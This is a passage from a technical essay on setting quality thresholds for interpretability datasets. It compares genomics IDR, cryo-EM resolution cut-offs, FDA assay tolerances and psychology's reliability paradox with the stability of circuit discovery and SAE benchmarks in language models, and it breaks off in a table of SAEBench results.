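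local idr = π₀h₀ / (π₀h₀ + π₁h₁)

where h₀ and h₁ are the probability densities of the two scores in the irreproducible and reproducible groups. The local idr is the probability that the pair belongs to the irreproducible group.

Suppose the groups are equally large, and the reproducible one has a mean of 2.5, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A peak with hidden scores of 2.5 and 2.5 has a local idr of about 0.001. A peak with scores of 4 and 1 has the same average, but its local idr is about 0.90, because such a large disagreement is very unlikely in the reproducible group.

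Finally, the researcher sorts the peaks by local idr and keeps the longest list whose average stays within the cut-off. If the first six values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.30, a cut-off of 5% keeps the first five, whose average is 0.025, even though the fifth value is itself above 5%. A cut-off of 1% keeps only the first three. Landt and colleagues typically used 1%, while the 2020 standards use 5%.

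Two good replicates for the protein RAD21 shared roughly 30,000 peaks at the 1% level, but two poor replicates for SPT20 shared only six. ENCODE had already flagged the SPT20 data for low enrichment.

### Rescue and self-consistency

A low number of reproducible peaks could mean that the experiment failed, or that the protein binds in few places. To tell these apart, researchers pool the reads from both replicates, split them at random into two halves called pseudoreplicates, and repeat the IDR analysis. The halves differ only in which reads happened to fall into each, so they indicate roughly how much agreement the sequencing depth allows. This gives two ratios:

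rescue ratio = Np / Nt

self-consistency ratio = N₁ / N₂

Nt is the number of reproducible peaks between the true replicates, and Np is the number between the pooled halves. Researchers also split each replicate's reads into halves and count the reproducible peaks between them. N₁ is the larger of these two counts and N₂ is the smaller.

An experiment on the protein GATA2 described by Lee, Jung and colleagues had 9,116 reproducible peaks between its replicates and 20,996 between the pooled halves, giving a rescue ratio of 2.3. The individual replicates yielded 25,073 and 2,772 peaks, giving a self-consistency ratio of 9.0. Both ratios exceed 2, and the second suggests that the cause was one replicate being much weaker than the other.

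Two equally bad replicates can pass both tests. Suppose each yields five peaks on its own, the two share six in the joint analysis, and the pooled halves share eight. The ratios are 5/5 = 1.0 and 8/6 ≈ 1.3, although the experiment found almost no peaks. The ratios therefore have to be used with a measure of enrichment.

ENCODE is less clear about what happens when a dataset misses the cut-off than about the cut-off itself. Its *Terms and Definitions* gives a dataset a yellow flag and the status "acceptable" if one ratio is above 2, and an orange flag and the status "concerning" if both are. The 2020 standards repeat that one ratio below 2 is acceptable, but the same page also says that an experiment passes only if both are below 2. A dataset with ratios of 1.5 and 3 could therefore pass or fail, depending on which rule a researcher applied.

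### Flags, and what they miss

ENCODE often flags a weak dataset instead of withholding it. ENCODE's *Audits* explains that the flag's colour shows how severe the problem is. According to *Status Terminology*, an experiment with a red flag can't be released, and somebody must explain every orange flag. Laboratories have also repeated experiments because of poor measurements. For example, two replicates for the protein EGR1 had low enrichment and few peaks, so researchers ran the experiment again and replaced the original data with the better results.

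ENCODE's *Data standards* says that no single measurement identifies all good or all bad samples, and recommends several, including inspection by eye. ENCODE also tells users that whether a dataset is good depends on what they need it for. For example, Landt and colleagues explain that marginal data can be enough to work out which DNA sequence a protein prefers, since the strongest few peaks suffice. They add that finding which proteins bind together at the same sites requires the best data, because one weak dataset can hide many shared sites.

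Flagging a dataset instead of rejecting it can keep useful data available, as a case from the sister project modENCODE shows. The project initially held back its data on the worm protein ELT-2 because the top 40% of peaks did not agree well enough between replicates. *Deactivation of the GATA Transcription Factor ELT-2 Is a Major Driver* used the data anyway, after confirming that the protein's targets included more intestinal genes than expected by chance. ELT-2 helps the intestine develop, so this is good evidence that the data contained real signal.

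Agreement between replicates is also little evidence that the experiment measured the right protein. An antibody that binds the wrong protein will probably do so in both replicates, and the IDR will look excellent. ENCODE therefore tests antibodies separately. Of the 227 commercial antibodies that Landt and colleagues tested, only 44 met the standard and worked in these experiments. Mendoza-Parra and Gronemeyer (2014), in *Assessing quality standards for ChIP-seq and related massive parallel sequencing-generated datasets*, point out that good samples can also look irreproducible if laboratories sequence them too lightly. They also object that the IDR depends on the choice of peak caller. Lee, Jung and colleagues answer that using ranks removes much of this dependence, though it can't recover a peak that the caller never listed.

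*Variable reproducibility in genome-scale public data* (Devailly, Mantsoki and colleagues, 2015) identified 57 conditions in which ENCODE had studied the same protein in the same type of cell, under the same treatment, more than once without merging the results. In 18 of them, over half of the peaks in one replicate were missing from another. In another 13, the lists differed mainly because one experiment was more sensitive and found at least twice as many peaks. Only the remaining 26 conditions counted as similar.

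These differed in antibody, laboratory or DNA preparation method, whereas ENCODE's own gates compare matched replicates. Of the 18 discordant conditions, 5 involved different antibodies. So the study shows that results can repeat well within one laboratory and badly elsewhere, not that the IDR failed. A gate based on matched replicates can't detect that kind of disagreement. *A Statistical Framework for Measuring Reproducibility and Replicability of High-Throughput Experiments* (2026) addresses this with a model that scores agreement within and between sources at the same time.

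Calibrating a cut-off requires an archive of comparable datasets, all measured in the same way. Even for a simple rule such as "reject anything worse than the bottom 5%", researchers need 59 independently produced datasets to be 95% sure that the worst one falls in that bottom 5%. *MIB* covers only a handful of tasks, and splitting them into thousands of smaller datasets wouldn't help because datasets from the same templates tend to share the same faults.

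### Deriving a cut-off from noise

Electron microscopists don't need an archive because they have a model of their noise. To find a protein's structure, they freeze many copies in a thin layer of ice and photograph them with a weak electron beam, which makes each image very noisy. Software works out the orientation of each copy and combines the images into a three-dimensional map. Researchers then need to know how fine a detail in the map they can trust.

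Electron microscopists split their images at random into two halves and build a map from each. A Fourier transform separates each map into coarse and fine detail, and a program correlates the two maps at each level of detail. This Fourier shell correlation, F, is usually close to 1 for the overall shape and falls towards 0 for the finest detail. The resolution of the map is the level of detail at which F drops below the cut-off, conventionally 0.143. If that happens at 3 ångströms (0.3 nanometres), researchers shouldn't interpret anything finer. The cut-off therefore limits the claims they can make from the map without rejecting the whole dataset.

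Peter Rosenthal and Richard Henderson derived the figure in 2003. Suppose that, at some level of detail, both half-maps contain the same signal with variance s, plus independent noise with variance n. Their correlation is F = s / (s + n). Averaging the half-maps reduces the noise variance to n/2, so the full map's correlation with a perfect, noiseless map is

C = √(s / (s + n/2)) = √(2F / (1 + F))

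This is the same formula as the noise ceiling in neuroscience, with F in place of the split-half correlation. Rosenthal and Henderson required C to be at least 0.5:

√(2F / (1 + F)) = 0.5

2F = 0.25 + 0.25F

F = 0.25 / 1.75 = 1/7 ≈ 0.143

At this point each half-map contains six times as much noise as signal, and the full map three times as much. The requirement of 0.5 comes from X-ray crystallography, where it corresponds to an average error of about 60 degrees in the phases of the waves that make up a map. Crystallographers had found that they could still interpret such maps, so the cut-off depends on human judgement. Because nobody can compare the full map with the truth, the derivation converts that judgement into a number that researchers can check on the two half-maps.

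This also explains why 0.143 isn't simply a laxer version of the older cut-off, F = 0.5. Under that rule, the half-maps must have a correlation of 0.5, which implies a correlation of 0.82 between the full map and the truth.

Marin van Heel and Michael Schatz objected in 2005 that no fixed cut-off can be right, because the number of data points varies with the level of detail. If two maps contain only noise, their correlation over n independent points has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With 50 points, that is 0.14, so noise alone would exceed the 0.143 cut-off about one time in six. With 10,000 points, it is 0.01, and a correlation of 0.143 is overwhelming evidence of a shared signal. The derivation also assumes that signal and noise are uncorrelated, which is true on average but only approximately so in a small sample.

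They proposed a cut-off that changes with n and requires half a bit of information per data point. It is about 0.31 for 100 points and 0.19 for 10,000, and approaches 0.17 as n grows. The objection is correct, but its importance depends on the map. For fine detail in a large map, n is usually high and the two criteria give similar resolutions. For small maps or coarse detail, a fixed 0.143 can be badly misleading.

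The same applies to an interpretability dataset with few examples. A split-half correlation of 0.143 across 50 attention heads would be almost meaningless, regardless of the value the formula gives for C.

### Einstein from noise

The derivation also assumes that the noise in the two halves is independent, and this assumption can fail much more seriously. To align noisy images, software often shifts and rotates each one until it best matches a reference picture. Richard Henderson drew attention to the danger in 2013 with an example known as "Einstein from noise". If the reference is a photograph of Albert Einstein and the images contain only random noise, the average of the aligned images still looks like Einstein.

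This happens because the software positions each image where its noise most closely resembles the reference. These chance resemblances line up across images, so averaging reinforces them and cancels out the rest of the noise.

As a rough calculation, suppose software aligns noise images of 100 × 100 pixels to a photograph of Einstein, and tries 1,000 positions per image that behave like independent attempts. The best of 1,000 random matches is on average 3.24 standard deviations above chance. After averaging 1,000 images, the part that resembles Einstein has a total variance of 3.24² = 10.5, and the remaining noise has 10,000/1,000 = 10. The average therefore correlates with the photograph at √(10.5/20.5) = 0.72. If a researcher aligns another 1,000 noise images to the same photograph, the two averages correlate at 10.5/20.5 = 0.51, far above the 0.143 cut-off, although neither set contains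 any signal.

In 2013, Henderson, van Heel and Sriram Subramaniam each argued that a published structure of an HIV surface protein might be the product of this kind of bias. The team that produced it disagreed. Today microscopists usually process the two halves of the data separately from an early stage. They also blur any shared starting reference until it contains no fine detail, so any fine detail on which the halves agree has to come from the images.

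Masks can cause a similar problem. Researchers often cut away the empty space around the protein, and if they use the same sharp-edged mask on both half-maps, the shared edges raise the correlation. Shaoxia Chen and colleagues proposed a check in 2013: replace the fine detail with random values, process the data again, and measure the correlation F_random that remains. The corrected value is

F_true = (F − F_random) / (1 − F_random)

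This has the same form as Garg's normalised score with a ceiling of 1 and a floor equal to the correlation that the processing alone produces.

Interpretability datasets can easily contain such shared references. If a researcher randomly splits prompts built from four templates, both halves contain all four, so any quirk of the templates counts as signal. Splitting by template avoids this. SAEs can also share a reference. In the softest control of Korznikov and colleagues, each direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If two such SAEs started from the same random directions and then changed in unrelated ways, matching features could still have a cosine of 0.8² = 0.64 with each other. The SAEs would appear to have found the same features, even though the similarity came entirely from their shared starting point.

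To derive a cut-off this way, researchers need a noise model that describes what the two halves share and what varies independently. Even then, comparing the halves won't reveal an error common to both. If a microscopist has the magnification slightly wrong, both half-maps will have the same wrong size and still agree.

### Setting a tolerance by use

Drug regulators base their requirements on how a measurement will be used. When a company tests a drug, laboratories measure its concentration in volunteers' blood, and the results help determine the dose or show whether a generic version matches the original. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its requirements for these methods in guidance in 2018, and in 2022 it adopted an international guideline that keeps the main limits.

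Before using a method, a laboratory tests it on samples with known concentrations. For chromatography, the usual technique for small-molecule drugs, the average result must lie within 15% of the true value, and the coefficient of variation (CV) must not exceed 15%. Both limits rise to 20% at the lowest concentration the method is meant to measure, where the same absolute error is a larger share of the result.

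The laboratory must also check each batch of study samples, called a run, by including control samples with low, medium and high concentrations, usually at least two of each. At least two thirds of all controls, and at least half at each concentration, must come within 15% of their true values. If they don't, the laboratory rejects the run and measures the study samples again.

The share that must pass matters as much as the 15%. With six controls and normally distributed errors centred on the true value, the probability that a run passes is:

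| CV of the method | Runs that pass |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | 99% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 15% | 65% |
| 20% | 38% |

A method with a CV exactly at the 15% limit would fail about one run in three, so laboratories have good reason to aim well below it. But a method with a CV of 20%, which should have failed validation, would still pass more than a third of its runs. The gate on each run therefore works only because the laboratory has already validated the method on many more samples.

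The limits suit their purpose reasonably well. To show that a generic drug matches the original, a company usually has to demonstrate that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average blood levels lies between 80% and 125%. Suppose the same person's levels vary by 30% from one occasion to the next. An assay with a CV of 15% raises the total variation to √(0.30² + 0.15²) = 33.5%, so the trial needs about 25% more volunteers for the same precision. An assay with a CV of 30% would double the number needed. A constant error matters less here because it affects both drugs equally and cancels out of the ratio. It would matter much more to a doctor who has to keep a patient's level below a toxic concentration.

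However, the FDA's limits, including the 15%, go back to a 1990 conference where regulators and industry scientists agreed on what was both achievable and good enough, not to a calculation of such costs. In practice, this route also relies on experience, but unlike the others, it lets the cut-off change with the use. For methods based on antibodies, which are less precise, the corresponding limits are 20% and 25%. The 2018 guidance also accepts less extensive validation for early decisions inside a company than for evidence that supports a drug's approval.

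Control samples, like model organisms, can differ from the real cases they stand in for. Technicians make them by adding the drug to blank blood plasma, but a volunteer's sample also contains products the body makes as it breaks down the drug. Some of these can turn back into the drug during storage or interfere with the measurement. The FDA therefore requires laboratories to measure some of the volunteers' own samples twice. For chromatography, at least two thirds of the repeat results must differ from the original by no more than 20% of the average of the two. Repeating the measurement can reveal an unstable sample, but not interference that has the same effect both times.

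Setting a tolerance requires knowing how much harm an error would do, which in interpretability depends on the decision the dataset will inform. Suppose a laboratory is choosing the better of two lie detectors and can accept wrong labels that shrink the measured gap between them by at most a tenth. By the formula for wrong labels, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, so the two error rates, *a* and *b*, can total at most 0.10. FIBS is within this limit, with a total of about 0.015, but Harm Pressure exceeds it, with a total of 0.47 if every disagreement in its audit was a real error. Harm Pressure could still be used to test whether a detector beats guessing, since a good detector would score well above 0.5 despite the wrong labels.

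## Whether the same circuit is found again

Researchers can test a circuit by drawing another sample of prompts, repeating the whole search and checking whether it returns the same connections. Electron microscopists run a similar test when they build a map twice from separate halves of the data. If the second search returns different connections, a dataset that scores methods against one particular circuit may reward methods that match it by chance.

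### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. They used three tasks: the giving task, subject–verb agreement, and a task where the model should complete "a war lasted from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a number above 52. They searched for circuits with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and counterfactual prompts.

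For each task, they drew 100 datasets at random from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They reran the entire discovery procedure on each dataset and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They also repeated the search on fresh datasets from the same generator, and on paraphrased prompts:

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean for the five combinations in all three tests |
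|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the paraphrase test left out subject–verb agreement.

Circuits from resampled datasets agree much less than circuits from fresh ones, which is odd because an average over a resampled dataset should vary about as much as an average over a fresh dataset of the same size. The circuits also differed in quality. For the base Llama model on the giving task, circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh data. The two tests therefore probably differed in something else, such as the size of the datasets or of the circuits, and 0.561 may not measure sampling variation alone. Even if the search finds the same circuit again, a circuit that disagrees with the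 model on 66% of prompts is a poor explanation of it.

Changing the method's settings had even larger effects. For the instruction-trained Llama on the year task, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. The selection of connections was not random, though. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections. Only a handful of connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

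In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small and the giving task, taking every setting from published code. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. However, the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a large difference in size keeps the index low even when one circuit contains the other. For example, a circuit of 10 connections inside one of 10,000 has an index of 0.001. Going by the sizes Mahale lists, this effect alone limits the index to 0.04 or less in about 47% of pairs.

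The claims a researcher would draw from the circuits are a better indication of reproducibility. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour is located. The most common statement placed it in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs placed the behaviour in different layers, compared with 38% for random circuits.

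### How small changes produce a different circuit

Most methods score every connection and keep those with the highest scores. Connections near the cut-off often have almost equal scores, so small shifts in the scores can change many of the connections kept. Suppose five connections score 0.90, 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and the researcher keeps the top three. On a new sample, the same connections score 0.89, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52. No score has moved by more than 0.03, but two of the three chosen connections are different, and the Jaccard index between the two selections is 1/5 = 0.2.

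Some methods then delete any connection that no longer leads anywhere, so losing one connection can remove several more. The index counts all these losses equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core inside an unstable circuit.

### A threshold of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, and otherwise report caveats about its structure. This is a complete quality gate because it sets both a threshold and a consequence for missing it, though the consequence is mild.

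The index is easier to interpret as a share of connections. If two circuits are the same size and have a share s of their connections in common, then

J = s / (2 − s), so s = 2J / (1 + J)

An index of 0.8 means that the circuits share 89% of their connections, and 0.561 means 72%. Of the eight combinations of model and task with resampling results, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement passed the gate, with an index of 1.00. Under the same method's usual settings, the circuit for that combination has only one connection. Finding one connection repeatedly is a real result, but a much easier test than finding twenty.

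Large circuits have the opposite problem, because they overlap by chance. Suppose each of two random circuits holds a fraction f of all N connections. On average they share f²N connections, and together they cover 2fN − f²N, so the index to expect by chance is about

J₀ = f²N / (2fN − f²N) = f / (2 − f)

A correction of the same form as Krippendorff's alpha sets chance to 0 and perfect agreement to 1:

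corrected index = (J − J₀) / (1 − J₀)

To get a corrected index of 0.8, the raw index has to rise with the size of the circuit:

| Share of connections in the circuit | Chance index | Raw index needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.801 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Random circuits with 90% of the model's connections would pass the uncorrected gate. Circuits can be nearly that large in practice. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary search needed 80% of GPT-2 small's connections to reach its best accuracy on unfamiliar giving sentences. Two random circuits of that size would have an index of 0.67.

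Random circuits are still a lenient comparison, because a method may favour certain connections on every task, such as those that lead straight to the output. A method that ignored its data and always returned the same circuit would score a perfect 1, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks would reveal such a bias, and could replace J₀ in the correction.

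Whether a circuit passes the gate also depends on whether researchers count connections or components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections but only 156 attention heads and other main components. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, selects whole components and reports indices of 0.80 to 0.92 over three random seeds on several model families. These results would pass or nearly pass, but they don't show that the connections are stable.

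A mean can hide whether the results fall into separate groups. If a search alternated evenly between two circuits with nothing in common, about half the pairs would have an index of 1 and the rest 0, giving a mean of about 0.5. A search that always got about two thirds of the connections right could have the same mean. Méloux and colleagues saw several peaks in some of the results for GPT-2 small, so researchers should look at the whole distribution before interpreting the mean.

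### A better score, and different wordings

Wu, Tonin and Cevher reply that some of the instability comes from EAP-IG's score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a connection's activation by the average gradient, even if the activation changes mostly while the gradient is near zero. For example, if a prompt changes in two steps, the activation might rise by 1 in the first step, when the gradient is 1, and by 9 in the second, when the gradient is 0. The connection contributes 1 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 1 to the change in output, but EAP-IG gives it 10 × 0.5 = 5, which ranks it above a connection correctly scored at 4.

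Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change and the gradient at each step before adding the results, so it gives the correct 1. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used both methods to find circuits on each set. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP didn't become more stable by choosing irrelevant connections.

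Wu and colleagues don't think a better score will stop circuits from changing with the wording of the prompt. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb sentences. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them.

In one case, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" was applied to "The teachers the parent". The circuits found for the two sentences had a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second sentence, the full model gave the expected verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones. With the first sentence's circuit, the wrong forms got 22 points more than the expected ones. One pair of sentences can't show how common such failures are, but here the low overlap reflected a difference in function.

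They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways, which is a problem for anyone who wants to control a model's behaviour through a single circuit. A test dataset can avoid this problem by stating which templates its circuit covers. Training models with very few non-zero weights makes circuits smaller, but it didn't merge the circuits for different templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in Python code, the average overlap between the templates' circuits was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary one.

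This seems to conflict with the index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues got for paraphrases. The results may differ because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues searched one sentence at a time. If half of the prompts in every dataset use one circuit and half use another, the search will return much the same combination of the two each time. A large enough dataset can therefore pass the stability gate easily even if it mixes mechanisms.

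### Leaving out borderline connections

Another approach is to leave some parts of the network undecided. Anani and colleagues run an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the data and count how often it selects each part. They keep a part if they are confident that the search would select it in more than a share τ of all such subsets, and reject it if they are confident that the search would omit it that often. They abstain on the remaining parts and leave them out of the circuit too.

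The result comes with a guarantee. With p as the probability of deleting each example, no decision about a kept or rejected part would change if somebody added, removed or replaced up to

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

examples, rounded down. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. For image networks, τ was 0.95 and p was 0.6, so r is 1: the circuit is safe against one change among 50 pictures. For one language task, p was 0.99 and r was 59, although the dataset contained only 100 prompts. At that setting, a subset contains one prompt on average, and 37% of subsets would contain none. The guarantee is valid, but it covers a circuit built mostly from what the search finds on single prompts.

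On image data, certified circuits had an average overlap of 0.973 over 40 reruns, and even the least stable of 100 classes stayed above 0.95. These figures aren't comparable to 0.561, because the reruns used the same pictures and redrew only the random deletions. In a harder test, the search was repeated on other picture collections, and certified circuits also generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, except on a collection of objects from outside the original classes.

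Abstaining didn't reduce accuracy in these experiments. On the giving task, the certified circuit answered every prompt correctly with 13% of GPT-2 small's connections, while the ordinary search needed 30%. But a connection can be borderline because it matters only for some prompts, and a circuit without it would be incomplete for those. Stability is also a weak guide to importance. *CIRCUS* (2026) compared circuits across 25 settings and found a correlation of 0.29 between how often a connection appeared and how much its removal mattered. Only 2.5% of connections appeared in all 25 settings.

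### Finding the cause of low agreement

A low index can mean that the dataset has too few prompts, that the method is weak, or that the prompts use several mechanisms. These call for different remedies, and only some of them involve changing the dataset. Three comparisons can help to tell them apart:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few prompts | Repeat the search with two, four and eight times as many | Agreement keeps rising |
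| Weak method | Keep the same prompts and use a more exact score | Agreement rises and faithfulness doesn't fall |
| Several mechanisms | Search each template separately and try each circuit on the others' prompts | Circuits agree within templates but fail on other templates |

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) ran the first comparison on image networks. It searched for each class's circuit 20 times at each of five dataset sizes, from 8 to 128 pictures, and agreement rose steadily with size. If agreement had levelled off well below the gate, collecting more pictures would not have helped. CEAP could serve as the better score in the second comparison, but exact effects would be more convincing, at least for a sample of connections.

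The third comparison needs the trial on other prompts, because low overlap alone doesn't show that two circuits work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading low overlap can be. It tested five Pythia models on sequences of random words in which a passage begins to repeat. The model has to copy the word that came next the first time. Some sequences used common words and others used rarer ones. The search method went through the connections one at a time and removed each one that barely affected the output.

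In the largest model, circuits for different frequency groups had a mean index of 0.366. Repeating the search on new sequences from the same group gave 0.385, so nearly all of the disagreement came from the search itself. The 0.366 figure alone therefore doesn't show that rare words have their own circuit.

Makou and colleagues then added the connections found in only one group's circuit to those shared by all groups. The accuracy gain on other groups' sequences was 81% to 97% of the gain on that group's own, so the connections that looked specialised were useful for almost any words.

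In the largest model, circuits found on common words got 72% of rare-word sequences right, while circuits found on rare words got 92% of common-word sequences right. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger, so a fair transfer test should use circuits of similar size.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and answering from memory. In six networks where removing components confirmed that the rules used different parts, the tests detected both different circuits and different functions. Any dataset that relies on a transfer test should include a positive control like this one.

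### When several circuits are equally good

Another possibility, suggested by the copying task, is that the network has redundant parts and several circuits explain its behaviour equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and unlike sampling error, it would remain even with unlimited data. In 2025, Méloux and other colleagues exhaustively searched small networks trained on logical functions and found many circuits that made no errors.

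Mahale, by contrast, argues that the circuits found for the giving task in GPT-2 small under different settings weren't interchangeable. Pairs of circuits hardly agreed more than chance on which prompts they answered correctly, with a kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.015. However, about a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest were right on about half of the prompts, no better than guessing between two names, so they don't count as rival explanations. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the larger and more accurate circuits, and that result is harder to dismiss. Researchers probably have to test for interchangeability on each task.

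Whether a method finds the same circuit again matters for any dataset that uses a published circuit as its answer key. *CircuitKIT* includes a discovery method called CD-T, whose circuit for the giving task is as faithful as those of the EAP family but contains none of the published attention heads. CD-T would therefore score zero on a benchmark that counted published heads, but as high as the EAP family on one that measured faithfulness. Unless researchers built the circuit into the network, a dataset should not penalise a method for finding a different one until both circuits have gone through a transfer test.

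### Agreement on a wrong circuit

A search can return the same wrong circuit every time. If a score is consistently too low for backup heads, for example, the search will leave them out of all 100 circuits, and adding prompts will only make the omission more stable. Resampled datasets also share the faults of the original, since they contain no new templates or objects.

Certification has the same limit. For the class "digital watch", Anani and colleagues found that their method abstained on parts of the network that respond to hands and wrists, and kept parts that respond to dials. This worked because only some of the pictures showed a wrist. If all 50 had shown one, the search could have selected the parts that respond to wrists in every subset, and the method would then have certified them.

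A researcher could run the stability test on a network with a known, planted circuit and count how many of the connections in a stable circuit belong to the planted one. If many do not, passing the gate at 0.8 would be weak evidence that a circuit found in an ordinary model is correct.

### Adapting the irreproducible discovery rate

Much of the trouble comes from applying a cutoff to the ranked connections before comparing circuits. The irreproducible discovery rate, which genomics researchers use to find where two rankings stop agreeing, compares the rankings before applying a cutoff. Wu and colleagues already rank all connections by the absolute size of their scores, so they have the rankings this method needs. The method would need several changes to work for circuits.

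The two rankings should come from separate prompts, preferably with separate templates. Two resampled datasets overlap too much, since about 40% of the original prompts will appear in both. Researchers would also have to compare signs, because a connection that strongly helps the right answer in one sample and strongly hurts it in the other has a high absolute score in both and would wrongly look reproducible.

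A more serious problem is that the method assumes unimportant items rank in no consistent order. In a fixed network, a trivial connection still has a small, definite average effect. With enough prompts, thousands of trivial connections would rank consistently, and the method would classify them as reproducible. The gate would therefore also need a minimum effect size, such as 1% of the difference between the clean and counterfactual outputs. Connections into the same head also tend to have related scores, so 32,491 connections provide much less evidence than the same number of independent measurements. Researchers could use networks with planted circuits to check whether about 5% of the chosen connections are wrong when the nominal rate is 5%.

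ENCODE's rescue ratio could also be useful here. A researcher would count the reproducible connections between two sets of templates, then pool the prompts, split them randomly in half and count again. The ratio is the second count divided by the first. If the random halves share 400 connections and the separate templates share 100, the ratio is 4. The dataset has enough prompts to give repeatable results, so the model probably uses different connections for the two sets of templates. If the counts were 60 and 50, the ratio would be only 1.2, and the researcher should first check whether more prompts or a better score would raise both counts.

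## Whether a dataset can tell a better method from a worse one

Researchers build most benchmarks to compare methods, but rerunning a circuit search only checks whether a single method gives consistent results. A dataset can give each method the same score on every run and still be useless for comparing them, because all the methods get similar scores. Psychologists had the same problem when they used classic laboratory tasks to compare people.

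### The reliability paradox

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of printed colour words. They find it harder to say "blue" when the word is "red". According to *Reliability and statistical power*, researchers can show this effect even in small samples. But Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) reported in *The reliability paradox* that tasks of this kind are poor at ranking people. Someone with one of the largest effects in the first session may well have an ordinary one in the next.

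*Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains how both can be true. An average delay of 30 milliseconds is easier to detect when everybody slows down by about that much than when people vary a lot. Psychologists may therefore have favoured tasks on which people barely differ, which are the worst ones for telling people apart.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how well a task ranks people:

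ICC = variance between subjects / total variance

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance between subjects divided by the total variance, which is the variance between subjects plus the error variance. In a benchmark, the subjects are methods. Suppose each method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the methods' true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.02, the ICC is 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.5. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, it is 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0004) = 0.9. With normally distributed scores, one run of each method puts a random pair in the right order 75% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, although the noise is the same.

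The ICC therefore depends on both the dataset and the methods being compared, and it is easy to inflate. Four methods with true scores of 0.78, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82, each with an error of 0.02, have an ICC of 0.40. Adding a random baseline that scores 0.50 raises the ICC to 0.98, but the four real methods are as hard to separate as before.

Subtracting one score from another usually lowers the ICC. Several interpretability scores are differences of this kind, including a probe's selectivity. The Stroop effect is also a difference, between two reaction times, and *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* notes that researchers often blame such differences for low reliability. People who are fast in one condition tend to be fast in the other, so subtraction removes most of what distinguishes them and keeps the error of both measurements. Suppose two scores each have an ICC of 0.9, as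 in the second case above, and their true values correlate at 0.95. The variance between methods in the difference is 2 × 0.0036 × 0.05 = 0.00036, while the error variance doubles from 0.0004 to 0.0008, so the ICC of the difference is only 0.31.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out, contrary to several earlier papers, that low reliability also weakens comparisons between groups. If two families of methods differ by 0.06 on average and the true standard deviation within each family is 0.02, the gap is three standard deviations. Measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduces the gap to 2.1 standard deviations.

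Psychologists have tried two remedies. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows that reliability rises with the number of trials, because more trials reduce the error. By the same logic, averaging nine independent runs would raise a benchmark's ICC from 0.5 to 0.9. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes tasks redesigned to encourage people to process the conflicting information. Two of them gave reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials. Similarly, a benchmark could use examples on which methods differ more.

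### Five runs on one sparse autoencoder

Chanin checked whether SAEBench can tell better SAEs from worse ones. The audit began with five runs of each test, with different random seeds, on one fixed SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features. Since the SAE never changed, all the variation came from the tests. These are some of the results:

| Test | What a high score means | Mean | CV | Smallest trustworthy difference |
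|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | A probe on five features recognises a concept (113 datasets) | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | A probe on one feature recognises a concept (5 datasets) | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | Editing features changes one fact about a city and spares the others | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
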